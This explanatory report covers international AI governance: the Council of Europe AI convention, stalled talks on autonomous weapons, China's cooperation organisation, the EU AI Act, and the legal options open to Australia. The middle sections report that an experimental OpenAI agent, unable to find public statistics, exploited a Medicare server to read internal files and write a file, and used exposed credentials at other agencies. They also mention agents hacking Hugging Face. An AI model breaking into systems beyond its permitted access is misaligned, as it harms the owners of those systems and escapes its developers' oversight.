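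The Council of Europe's own Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, was also worried. CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* quotes its non-binding call for member states to recognise, when they ratify, that the convention applies fully to private actors.

### Security, defence and unreleased models

The convention does not cover national defence. A party also need not apply it to activities that protect its national security, even if a private company carries them out. Other international law still applies to those activities. For example, Israel signed the convention, but Reiners said the treaty would not affect Israel's use of AI to select targets in Gaza.

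The explanatory report does not support reading the national security exemption so broadly that a government could apply it to its whole frontier AI industry. If a system has both security and other uses, the convention still covers the other uses. For example, it would still cover a chatbot on sale to the public even if an intelligence agency had bought it too.

The exclusion for research is probably the most important one for frontier developers. The convention does not apply to research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A laboratory could therefore train an extremely capable model and keep it for internal research without the convention applying. If the laboratory later releases the model, the drafters expect its design and development to comply in principle, but the training run will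 already be over.

The convention's condition about testing might have covered the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, because a test that lets agents reach other people's computers could threaten those people's privacy. OpenAI's lawyers could answer that the company never planned such a test, so the exclusion should still protect it. The convention gives no court or agency the power to settle such a disagreement.

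### Oversight by the parties themselves

Each party must report to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that. The conference is made up of the parties' own representatives. It can discuss problems, recommend how to interpret the convention and help parties resolve disputes amicably. It has no inspectors, so it relies mainly on what governments choose to report, and it cannot fine a state or a company.

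Under article 29, parties that disagree about the convention must negotiate or use another peaceful means of their choice. Neither can use the article to take the other to court without its agreement. The closest thing to a penalty is article 23, which allows the conference to restrict the participation of a state that has lost its membership of the Council of Europe over serious human rights violations. The conference can take similar measures against a party from outside Europe. Neither provision covers a state that simply lets its AI companies ignore the rules.

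Enforcement would have to happen inside each country. Article 26 of the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI requires every party to have at least one independent body with the powers, expertise and resources to oversee compliance. This national regulator could inspect or fine a developer if the country's own law allowed it. If a party had chosen voluntary measures, the regulator might have nothing to enforce.

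The European Court of Human Rights offers an indirect route to enforcement. It issues binding judgments against Council of Europe members under an older treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights, and Stoyanova notes that it regularly draws on other Council of Europe treaties when interpreting that convention. This might help a Norwegian who lost a benefit because of a faulty algorithm. The court has no jurisdiction over the United States or China.

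Adding stronger oversight to the convention later would be difficult because an amendment takes effect only when every party has accepted it. One government could therefore indefinitely block an amendment requiring inspections, though states that wanted inspections could write a supplementary treaty among themselves. Any party can leave the convention on a little over three months' notice.

### Who has signed and who has ratified

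The convention was still not in force on 23 October 2026. On that date, the Dutch government's list in the Dutch Treaty Database, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, showed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union. This matches notices from the Council of Europe, which keeps the official record. It announced the EU's ratification on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026) and gave the total as 21 signatories when Albania signed on 15 June (Council of Europe, 2026).

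The Dutch list shows that the United Kingdom and Norway have signed the convention but not ratified it, and France is not on the list. However, an August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) announced that the convention would enter into force on 1 November 2025 after ratifications by countries including these three.

To enter into force, the convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them by member states of the Council of Europe. The EU's ratification counts towards the five, but the EU is not a member state, so the convention needs four more, including at least three by members. Once it has them, three months must pass before it takes effect, on the first day of the following month. If four more signatories, three of them members, ratified on 15 January 2027, it would enter into force on 1 May.

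The table compares the places that produced notable AI models in 2025, as Stanford's AI Index counted them, with their position on the convention.

| Home state | Notable models, 2025 | Signed | Ratified |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 5 September 2024 | No |
| China (including Hong Kong) | 31 | No | No |
| South Korea | 5 | No | No |
| Canada | 1 | 11 February 2025 | No |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 5 September 2024 | No |
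| France | 1 | Through the EU only | Through the EU only |

France comes closest to being a home state that has ratified the convention, because agreements the EU concludes bind its member states. But the EU's declaration limits the convention to matters within the Union's powers.

The United States signed the convention under President Biden but has not ratified it, so it has almost no duties under it. The Trump administration opposes global AI governance, which makes ratification unlikely for now.

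Only the EU, members of the Council of Europe and the outside states that helped write the convention may sign it. Other countries, including China and South Korea, must wait until it is in force and then be invited, which requires the consent of every party. The convention could therefore take effect with, for example, the EU, Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and Moldova, even if the home countries of nearly all frontier developers had not joined.

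### How one state can block a text on autonomous weapons

The Framework Convention leaves out defence, but governments have discussed one military use of AI, autonomous weapons, for more than ten years under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Jurist, a legal news service, defines these weapons as systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. The CCW has 128 parties and five protocols, each on a type of weapon, such as landmines or blinding lasers. Supporters of new rules want a sixth protocol on autonomous weapons.

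The CCW's parties decide by consensus, so they adopt a text only if none of them objects. This gives all 128 parties a veto, compared with five states in the Security Council. Using a veto is also politically much easier in the CCW, because a government can object to a single word in a closed meeting. The threat of an objection is often enough to get a text weakened, since the other states know that if they refuse, they may get no agreement at all.

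Before the Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol. The UN Secretary-General had wanted such negotiations under way by the end of the year. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that he asked the delegates in a video message for "clear prohibitions and restrictions".

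Russia blocked the conference's agenda on the first day, but a clear majority backed the idea of a binding protocol by 2028, and then drafting began. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the drafts changed. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so his judgment of the result is predictable, but his account of the drafts is unusually detailed.

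| Time | What the draft called for |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiating a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone could explain |
| Friday night | "An instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
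| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

By two in the morning, supporters of a treaty had already given up any guarantee that the result would be binding. Russia reportedly still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were removed. The head of its delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. This may have been true, but it was also convenient for Russia, because the other delegates could not argue with Moscow directly.

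The conference gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to work on "an instrument". The parties will then decide whether to make it a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. That decision also needs consensus, so Russia or the United States can block a binding text again in 2028. A protocol would probably restrict particular weapons and how armies use them, and would not limit the training of general-purpose models.

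The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, Julien Thöni, called the compromise a "significant step forward". The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, was more guarded and spoke of a glass half full or half empty, according to the Associated Press's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the parties had not agreed to start negotiating a binding instrument immediately.

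Thöni's view has some merit. The experts now have a text to write and a deadline, and a refusal in 2028 will be easier to see. But states could still spend the two years arguing about what "elaborate" means, because the wording leaves that open.

### The majority for a treaty and the states against it

At the midpoint of the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 governments in favour. Stop Killer Robots is a coalition of campaign groups, and Jurist described the same count as including states that were only open to negotiating. Still, if all 98 are parties to the CCW, they make up 77% of its 128 parties, and a two-thirds vote of all parties would require only 86.

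Support was wider still in the General Assembly's disarmament committee, where 163 states backed a resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, and reportedly only five voted against. But a vote for an Assembly resolution does not commit a government to anything, whereas support for a binding instrument suggests that it might accept limits on its own army. Some of the 163 would probably drop out if the resolution became a treaty.

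Among the objecting states, Russia argues that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, already applies to autonomous weapons, according to Jurist. In an earlier working paper, Russia also wanted the talks to balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The United States preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions.

Existing law already prohibits armies from attacking civilians or causing excessive civilian harm, whatever weapon they use, and a badly written ban might exclude systems that make fewer mistakes than frightened soldiers. Most governments at the conference replied that the drafters of those laws did not have automated targeting in mind. If a machine chooses the target, for example, it may be unclear which human had to judge whether the expected civilian harm was excessive. A treaty could resolve this by requiring a named commander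 to approve each attack.

Versions of the text from the last days of the conference mostly clarified or codified existing law, so the argument that existing law is enough does not explain why Russia would object. The Associated Press report suggests a simpler motive: both countries are developing such weapons and want fewer restrictions. The war in Ukraine has made drones central to Russia's army, so it has a lot to lose from almost any restriction.

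### Negotiating without the consensus rule

Løvold concludes that states which want binding rules must now pursue them elsewhere. They could ask the General Assembly, which decides by majority, to open negotiations, or a few governments could invite others to a conference of their own. A state could then no longer stop others from writing a treaty, though it could still refuse to join.

States have negotiated a weapons ban outside the CCW before. In 1996 its parties tightened their rules on landmines but did not ban antipersonnel mines. Canada then started separate talks, and 122 states signed a full ban in Ottawa in December 1997. The United States, Russia and China have never joined.

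The mine ban shows what such a treaty can and cannot achieve. More than 160 states joined and destroyed tens of millions of stockpiled mines. American forces have barely used antipersonnel mines since 1991, which supporters attribute partly to the stigma the ban created. But Russia has laid them on a large scale in Ukraine, and in 2024 the United States agreed to supply them to the Ukrainian army. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left the treaty, citing the threat from Russia. Their withdrawal suggests that parties may not keep a ban for long if they feel threatened by a non-party.

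In 2017, 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons at a conference that the General Assembly had convened. No state with nuclear weapons has joined the treaty, and none has disarmed because of it.

Autonomous weapons may fall somewhere between these two cases. Many armies could give up landmines because they had other ways to defend a position, but a drone that keeps working when the enemy jams its radio link has no obvious substitute. A breach would also be harder to detect, because a software update could let a drone that had needed a human's approval attack on its own. A treaty without the main military powers would still oblige its parties to control their own forces and arms companies, and perhaps their exports. It could also make allies reluctant to buy or host forbidden systems, but it would not stop an American or Russian company from building them at home.

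Staying in the CCW keeps those powers in the negotiations, and a rule they accepted would be worth more than one they ignored. This argument was stronger ten years ago. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the expert group agreed on a text in September 2026, but Løvold describes it as heavily watered down. The Review Conference then weakened its own draft in much the same way. If Russia and the United States will only accept a text that changes nothing, their participation adds little. Governments could also pursue both routes, and the prospect of a treaty written without Russia and the United States might make the two countries more flexible before 2028.

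### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China has created an organisation rather than a list of prohibitions. Its premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. It launched a year later at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai with 29 signatory countries, most of them low- or middle-income, according to *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026).

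Mills describes an organisation concerned more with development and technology transfer than with safety or rights. Poorer countries have reason to find this appealing. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, says that researchers and developers in all of Africa have access to fewer than 1,000 of the graphics chips used for AI. A UN advisory body found in 2024 that 118 countries belonged to none of the main international initiatives on AI governance.

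An international organisation has only the powers that its members give it, usually in a founding treaty. Mills mentions no power to inspect laboratories, limit training runs or punish a member, and an organisation that shares technology would not need such powers. The 29 countries have signed, but signing alone does not show that they have ratified anything or accepted any duties.

Even if the organisation had such powers, the frontier developers it could most easily supervise would be Chinese, and China would have to agree. China already regulates those companies under its own law and has little reason to let 28 other governments supervise them.

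Mills calls the organisation a rival bloc that is attracting lower-income countries faster than the UN's institutions can reach them. But all 193 UN members can attend the Global Dialogue, and China told the Security Council in September that the UN should be the main channel for AI governance. The organisation's influence is more likely to come from what it supplies, because a government that relied on Chinese chips, models and training would have good reason to adopt Chinese technical standards, even if no treaty required it.

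## Claims between states when an AI system causes harm abroad

No AI treaty is in force, so a country that a foreign AI system has harmed must rely on the law of state responsibility, the older, general rules about what states owe one another. No state has yet tested these rules in a case about AI. The best example is the OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian government health website in June 2026. Australia has given no public sign that it plans a legal claim against the United States, but the facts are detailed enough to work out how one would go.

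### The Medicare portal incident

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the agency that runs it, publishes figures through a website called the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. In June OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it never meant to release and which lacked the full safeguards of its public products. One of the model's tasks was to find how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. OpenAI later said that the model was supposed to use published statistics and had difficulty finding them, in a statement that Gibson (2026) largely reproduces in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*.

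Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the Medicare service. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament, quotes OpenAI as saying that the model found a way, without an account or password, to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public interface. The model read parts of the internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and wrote a small test file to the server.

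OpenAI discovered this only when it reviewed billions of old training and evaluation runs, after its agents hacked Hugging Face in July. Its security team had documented the Medicare incident by 12 August. At 2:42 am on 10 September, the company emailed Services Australia's inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff found the message the following afternoon, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent it.

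In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, OpenAI apologised and admitted that its models had accessed government websites "in ways they were not authorised to". It named three bodies besides Services Australia. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*, reports that a model used login credentials embedded in a public map to take system settings and logs from the New South Wales crime statistics bureau. Agents also used an exposed key to download survey totals from Victoria's health department. They failed to get past the access controls at the Institute of Health and Welfare, and what they downloaded there appears to have been public. OpenAI found no evidence that its models had reached any individual's medical or crime records.

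The email of 10 September said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials at Services Australia, but the statement of 28 September lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. OpenAI may have learned more in the meantime. Still, much of the evidence about what the model did is in OpenAI's logs, so a claimant would depend heavily on the company for the facts.

### What Australia has done since

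The government ordered a review the day after Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public. The review's scope included whether existing offences, liabilities and penalties were sufficient, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Terms of Reference*. Departments also had to urgently check the security of their outdated computer systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026). On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered questions at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. Sam Altman did not attend, according to Pearlman's *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

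PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident* finds the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It recommends that the government consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents, with deadlines. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations and announced a new AI safety regulator. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the regulator will be able to penalise companies that breach their safety duties, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cyber incidents quickly. Legislation is due in 2027. These measures are aimed at AI companies and Australia's own defences, and none is a demand on the US government.

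### Whether OpenAI's conduct counts as American conduct

A state is responsible under international law only for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. The International Law Commission set out these tests in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but courts treat most of them as customary international law. Under four of the articles, a company's conduct could count as a state's.

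| Article | Whose conduct counts as the state's | OpenAI in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | The state's own organs, such as ministries, courts and armed forces | A private company |
| 5 | Bodies that the law empowers to use governmental authority, such as a firm running a prison | Researching drug spending uses no governmental authority |
| 8 | People acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control | No sign that any official ordered or directed the task |
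| 11 | People whose conduct the state acknowledges and adopts as its own | No sign that Washington has done so |

Article 8 is the most flexible of the four, but the International Court of Justice (ICJ) interprets it strictly. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the Court found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels and helped choose their targets. It still declined to treat the rebels' abuses as American acts, because nobody had proved that the United States had effective control over the operations in which they happened. OpenAI is much further from government control than the contras were. The Pentagon awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million in 2025, but being a customer doesn't give the Pentagon control over a training task about skin medicines.

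Article 11 requires more than approval. After militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran's leaders endorsed the occupation and decided to prolong it, and the ICJ held that this had made the militants' conduct Iran's own. For Article 11 to apply to the Medicare incident, the US government would have to do something comparable, such as taking the stolen files and announcing that it would keep them.

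The same tests would apply to a Chinese laboratory. State ownership alone is not enough, but a ministry's order to collect Australian health data would satisfy article 8 if Australia could prove the ministry gave it.

Even if Australia could attribute the conduct to the United States, it would still have to identify the obligation that the United States had broken. Governments disagree about whether entering another state's computers without damaging anything violates its sovereignty. France considers that it can, while the United Kingdom has denied since 2018 that any specific rule of this kind exists.

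### The duty to control what happens at home

A state can also break international law by failing to act. Under the duty of due diligence, it must take reasonable steps to stop activities on its territory from seriously harming other states. Australia's claim would be much more promising on this basis, because the conduct at issue would be the US government's own failure to regulate.

The United States won the classic case of this kind. In the 1920s and 1930s, sulphur dioxide from a privately owned smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, drifted across the border and damaged crops and timber in Washington State. An arbitral tribunal held in 1941 that a state may not allow its territory to be used in a way that causes such injury in another state, if the consequences are serious and the evidence is clear and convincing. Canada had to pay compensation. The tribunal also set operating rules for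 the smelter, which required instruments to measure the sulphur and limits that varied with the weather. It could do so only because Canada had agreed to the arbitration.

In *Corfu Channel* (1949), the ICJ found that Albania should have warned ships about mines it knew were in its waters. Two British destroyers had hit the mines in 1946, and more than forty sailors died. Although the court did not find that Albania had laid the mines, it concluded that nobody could have done so without Albania noticing, because Albania kept such a close watch on the strait. The judges added that control over territory does not by itself prove knowledge, but that a victim state may rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, since it can't investigate on the other state's territory.

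The most recent authority is the ICJ's July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. The Court described the duty to prevent significant harm to the environment as part of customary law and set a stringent standard of due diligence. A state can breach the duty by failing to regulate the emissions of private companies under its jurisdiction. A state's obligations depend partly on its capabilities and on the available scientific knowledge. If the same reasoning applied to AI, the United States would have to do a great deal, because it has both the laboratories and the experts.

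But the opinion is about the environment, which does not include a statistics server. The International Law Commission's 2001 draft rules on preventing cross-border harm also cover only activities that cause harm through their physical consequences. An agent that shut down a power station or released a toxic chemical would fit these precedents much better than one that copied files.

### Harm, knowledge and causation in the Medicare case

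The harm would be the weakest part of Australia's claim. The agent took internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and Services Australia had to spend time and money investigating and repairing the server. That is real damage, but it is much less serious than ruined farmland or dead sailors. Albanese himself called the direct implications "minor", which American lawyers would certainly quote, although he also said the incident was "completely unacceptable" and that other cases might be more serious.

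Proving that the US government knew of the intrusion would be nearly as difficult. The company's knowledge does not count as the government's, and OpenAI itself seems not to have noticed the intrusion until its review in the summer. There is no public evidence that the government knew earlier. If federal officials had learned of it in August and not warned Australia, Australia could rely on *Corfu Channel* to complain about that failure.

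Australia could argue instead that the US government should have foreseen the general risk. PM&C supports this to some extent, describing such incidents as "warnings months ago". But the same warnings were available to the Australian government, which had left a vulnerable server connected to the internet. Under article 39 of the Commission's articles, a victim's negligence can reduce its compensation.

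Finally, to obtain compensation, a state must show a sufficiently direct and certain causal link between the breach and the injury. The ICJ applied this test in 2007, when it held that Serbia had failed to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica but awarded Bosnia no money, because Bosnia had not shown that the genocide would have been averted if Serbia had met its obligations. Australia would need to name a measure the United States should have taken. A law that cut experimental agents off from the live internet might well have prevented the intrusion, while a law on incident reporting would only have shortened the delay.

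A claim over the June incident would therefore probably fail on the merits, but one over a similar incident in 2027 would be stronger. The US government now knows that agents in American training runs have broken into foreign government systems. PM&C notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have since disclosed comparable incidents outside Australia. If the US did nothing and another agent disabled a hospital network, the arguments about harm and knowledge would both favour the victim state.

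### Whether due diligence binds states in cyberspace

The United States would also deny that the duty applies to computer networks. In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed on a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly allow others to use their territory for wrongful acts by digital means. The General Assembly called on states to be guided by it.

Opponents of a binding duty rely on the norm's non-binding label. The United Kingdom argued that states would not have called the norm non-binding if they had already considered themselves bound. The United States told the UN in 2021 that it had not identified the state practice and sense of legal obligation needed to show a general obligation of due diligence, and Israel and New Zealand have expressed similar doubts. Opponents also have a practical concern that a country with a large share of the world's servers would face claims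 whenever anybody misused one.

France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan are among the states that accept a binding duty. They can answer that *Corfu Channel* laid down a general principle, so nobody needs to prove a separate customary rule for each new technology. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential but unofficial guide to the law of cyber operations, takes the same view. This seems the better reading of the 1949 judgment, which did not depend on anything specific to mines.

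Even the manual would give Australia only limited help. Under the manual, a state must act against a harmful operation that it knows about, but has no general duty to monitor networks or take preventive measures. Australia's published position is also cautious. It holds that a state "should" take reasonable steps to end a wrongful act coming from its territory if it is aware of the act and able to end it. Neither government was told about the Medicare intrusion until it was over.

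### Finding a court with jurisdiction

If Australia still wanted to proceed, it would need a court that could hear the case. The ICJ settles disputes between states, and every UN member is automatically a party to its Statute. But the Court can hear a claim only if both states have also accepted its jurisdiction in one of several ways.

Two states can sign a special agreement to submit their dispute to the International Court of Justice. A state can also accept the court's jurisdiction after another state has sued it, as Albania did in *Corfu Channel*. Either way, the United States would have to agree to defend a case after the harm had happened.

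A state can instead accept the Court's jurisdiction in advance, for disputes with any other state that has done the same. Australia has made such a declaration, but the United States announced in October 1985 that it was withdrawing its own. The government in Beijing told the UN in 1972 that it did not recognise the declaration China's previous government made in 1946, and it has never made one of its own. Of the five permanent members of the Security Council, only the United Kingdom still accepts jurisdiction in this way, with exceptions.

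Many treaties contain a clause that sends disputes about them to the ICJ. Australia and the United States are both parties to the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which requires them to make hacking a crime, but its article 45 allows a dispute to go to the ICJ only if both sides agree. The newer UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, has a stronger clause that lets a party go to the ICJ if negotiation and then arbitration fail, unless the other state opted out when it joined. The United States did not sign the convention at the opening ceremony in Hanoi in October 2025.

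Some other countries would have a slightly better chance. Japan and Germany have old treaties of friendship and commerce with the United States that include ICJ clauses. They would have to argue that an AI incident breached a treaty promise, such as one to protect Japanese property. The United States has also left treaties after adversaries used such clauses. In 2018, the Court ordered provisional measures against the United States under its 1955 treaty with Iran, and the US government announced the same day that it would end the treaty.

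The ICJ can give an advisory opinion without the consent of the states involved. The General Assembly can request one on any legal question by a vote in which no state has a veto, as it did for the climate opinion that Vanuatu and its allies sought. The Assembly could ask what states must do to prevent AI systems developed on their territory from causing serious harm abroad. The question would have to be general, because the judges may decline to answer if the request is really a way of deciding a dispute that one state has refused to bring before them. The opinion would not be binding, but it could still settle whether due diligence applies to AI, and governments, national courts and treaty negotiators would cite it.

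### What happened after Nicaragua won

Nicaragua sued the United States in April 1984 over its support for the contras and the mining of Nicaraguan harbours. Three days before the filing, the United States had tried to exclude disputes about Central America from its acceptance of the ICJ's jurisdiction, with immediate effect. The Court ruled that the United States had to give the six months' notice it had promised in 1946. The United States then stopped taking part in the case and withdrew its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction.

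The judges ruled for Nicaragua on most points in June 1986 and found that the United States owed reparations. Under article 94 of the UN Charter, a state must comply with a judgment against it, and if it doesn't, the other state can turn to the Security Council. Nicaragua did so. In July and again in October, eleven members voted for a resolution calling for full compliance, three abstained, and the United States vetoed it. The General Assembly then called for compliance by 94 votes to 3, without effect. A new Nicaraguan government, which wanted better relations and American aid, dropped the case in 1991 before the Court had set the amount of reparations.

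A judgment for Australia would face the same obstacle in the Council, and American courts would not enforce it either. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that an ICJ judgment is not automatically enforceable as domestic law. Congress would have to legislate before a judgment against the United States could affect OpenAI.

### Why the International Criminal Court cannot try companies

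The International Criminal Court (ICC), which is separate from the ICJ, can try only human beings, not states or companies, under Article 25 of its founding treaty, the Rome Statute. France proposed including companies when governments negotiated the statute in 1998. The proposal failed partly because many countries did not hold companies criminally liable under their own laws, and the ICC is meant to act only when national courts are unwilling or unable to.

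States chose this exclusion. The Special Tribunal for Lebanon interpreted its own powers differently, and in 2016 it convicted a newspaper company of contempt and fined it €6,000.

The Medicare incident would fall outside the ICC's powers even if the Court could try companies. It handles only genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression, and normally requires proof of intent and knowledge. Nobody has suggested that anyone at OpenAI intended the intrusion. That would change if an executive knowingly supplied an AI system to help an army attack civilians. Because Australia is a party to the Rome Statute, the ICC could try an American for such a crime committed on Australian territory, but the United States is not a party and would be very unlikely to hand the executive over.

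### Countermeasures and negotiation

A state wronged by another state can take countermeasures without going to court. A countermeasure is an act that would normally be illegal, such as suspending a treaty obligation, which the injured state takes to make the wrongdoer comply with its own obligations. Under the International Law Commission's articles, the injured state must first call on the other state to comply and normally offer to negotiate. Its response must be proportionate, may not involve force or violate fundamental human rights, and must stop once the other state complies.

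In 1978, for example, an arbitral tribunal accepted American countermeasures against France. France had prevented the airline Pan Am from switching to a smaller plane in London on its way to Paris, and the United States responded by moving to ban some Air France flights to Los Angeles.

Countermeasures are lawful only against a state that has broken international law, and a state that takes them does so at the risk of being wrong about the breach. Australia would struggle to prove any American breach, so suspending part of its trade agreement with the United States could put Australia itself in breach. Australia also has reason to be cautious because it relies on the United States for its defence.

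Australia is free to take unfriendly steps that break no obligation, known as retorsion. It could lodge a formal protest or cancel an official visit. It could also stop buying OpenAI's products for government use if its procurement rules and trade commitments allowed.

Negotiation is more likely to produce compensation. When a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars for the clean-up. The Soviet Union paid half of that in 1981 without admitting liability. Canada had a strong claim because the 1972 Space Liability Convention makes a launching state liable for damage on the ground regardless of fault. Under the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, states are also responsible for the space activities of their private companies. A similar clause in an AI treaty would remove the arguments about attribution and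 due diligence that make Australia's claim difficult. But the home states of the main developers would have to accept the clause, knowing that they were the states most likely to pay.

So far OpenAI has offered more than Washington has. Stanciuc reports that the company will fund a taskforce of independent Australian experts to propose better reporting rules, and will give Australian governments and businesses credits from a $1 billion cyber-defence fund. Both offers are voluntary, and OpenAI decides how much to give.

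### Australian law and Australian courts

Australia can avoid most of these problems by prosecuting the company. Its Criminal Code already prohibits unauthorised access to restricted data and applies when the result occurs in Australia, even if the defendant is abroad. But the prosecution must prove that the defendant intended to gain access and knew it was unauthorised. Prosecutors normally establish a company's intent through its managers or, in some cases, its corporate culture. If no human at OpenAI knew what the model was doing in June, a conviction would be hard to obtain. Several Australian experts called for a prosecution anyway. According to Information Age, Albanese did not answer directly when a reporter asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law.

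The review therefore suggested a separate "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if a model it developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Australia has had a comparable offence for foreign bribery since 2024. The proposal resembles the duty of due diligence, except that it would bind the developer directly and an Australian court could apply it without the US government's permission. Australia could not fairly apply it to the June incident, because human rights law forbids punishing conduct that was not a crime at the time.

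The government could also sue for the cost of its investigation and repairs. If an Australian court awarded damages, California's courts might enforce the judgment, since state law provides for recognising foreign money judgments that are not penalties. Alternatively, Australia could sue in the United States under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which allows victims of hacking, including governmental bodies, to recover certain losses above $5,000 and covers some computers outside the country. Australia would again have to show intentional access, so an American judge might have to decide whether a company intends what its agent does.

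Collecting a fine would depend on what assets OpenAI has in Australia. This may be why PM&C recommends encouraging frontier developers to set up research, training and safety work in the country, to "maximise leverage" over them.

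## How European Union law reaches developers based abroad

The European Union (EU) already has much of the leverage over AI developers that Australia wants. About 450 million people live in its 27 member states, and a company that sells them AI has to obey EU law even if it trains its models elsewhere.

Most international organisations can bind only states, but the EU's members gave it the power to pass regulations that apply directly to companies, without any national parliament having to act. A single government usually cannot block such a law. The EU's AI Act needed a majority in the European Parliament and the support of at least 15 governments representing 65% of the EU's population. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office.

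The United States never agreed to the AI Act, but the EU does not need its agreement because the Act regulates what companies supply within the EU. A developer that dislikes the conditions can choose not to supply the EU market.

### Which developers the AI Act covers

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024 and amended it in July 2026. The current text appears in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Under article 2, the Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. "Placing on the market" means making the model available there for the first time in the course of business, whether or not anyone pays. A Californian company that sells customers in Lyon access to such a model over the internet is therefore subject to the Act, even if it has no European office.

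The Act reaches further abroad for AI systems, the finished products that companies build on models. It can apply to a foreign system if people in the EU use its output, as when a New York firm uses one to rank job applicants for a client in Madrid. This rule does not cover the underlying model, so a model developer's own duties depend on whether the model has reached the EU market.

Under article 53 of the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must document how it trained and tested the model, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. They must test these models, including with simulated attacks, reduce the systemic risks, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents to the AI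 Office without undue delay. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP), which OpenAI's GPT-4 had probably passed by 2023.

Article 54 requires a foreign provider to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before entering the market. The representative checks the provider's paperwork, keeps it for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions. If the representative has reason to think that the provider is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. The Commission therefore has a contact in Europe, but the fines under article 101 fall on the provider, not the representative.

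### What the Commission can demand, and what it can fine

The Commission can demand a provider's documents and any other information it needs to check compliance (article 91). If that is not enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary (article 92). It can also ask the provider to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model (article 93).

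Article 93 uses the word "request", but a provider that intentionally or negligently ignores one can be fined under article 101. The table shows the Act's main maximum fines for a hypothetical company with annual worldwide turnover of €20 billion.

| Breach | Ceiling | For the €20 billion company |
|---|---|---|
| A model provider breaks its duties, withholds information or access, or ignores a requested measure | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | €600 million |
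| A company engages in a banned practice, such as selling a tool for making sexual images of real people without their consent | 7% or €35 million, whichever is higher | €1.4 billion |
| A company disobeys certain AI Office orders about an AI system | 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay | About €2.7 million a day |

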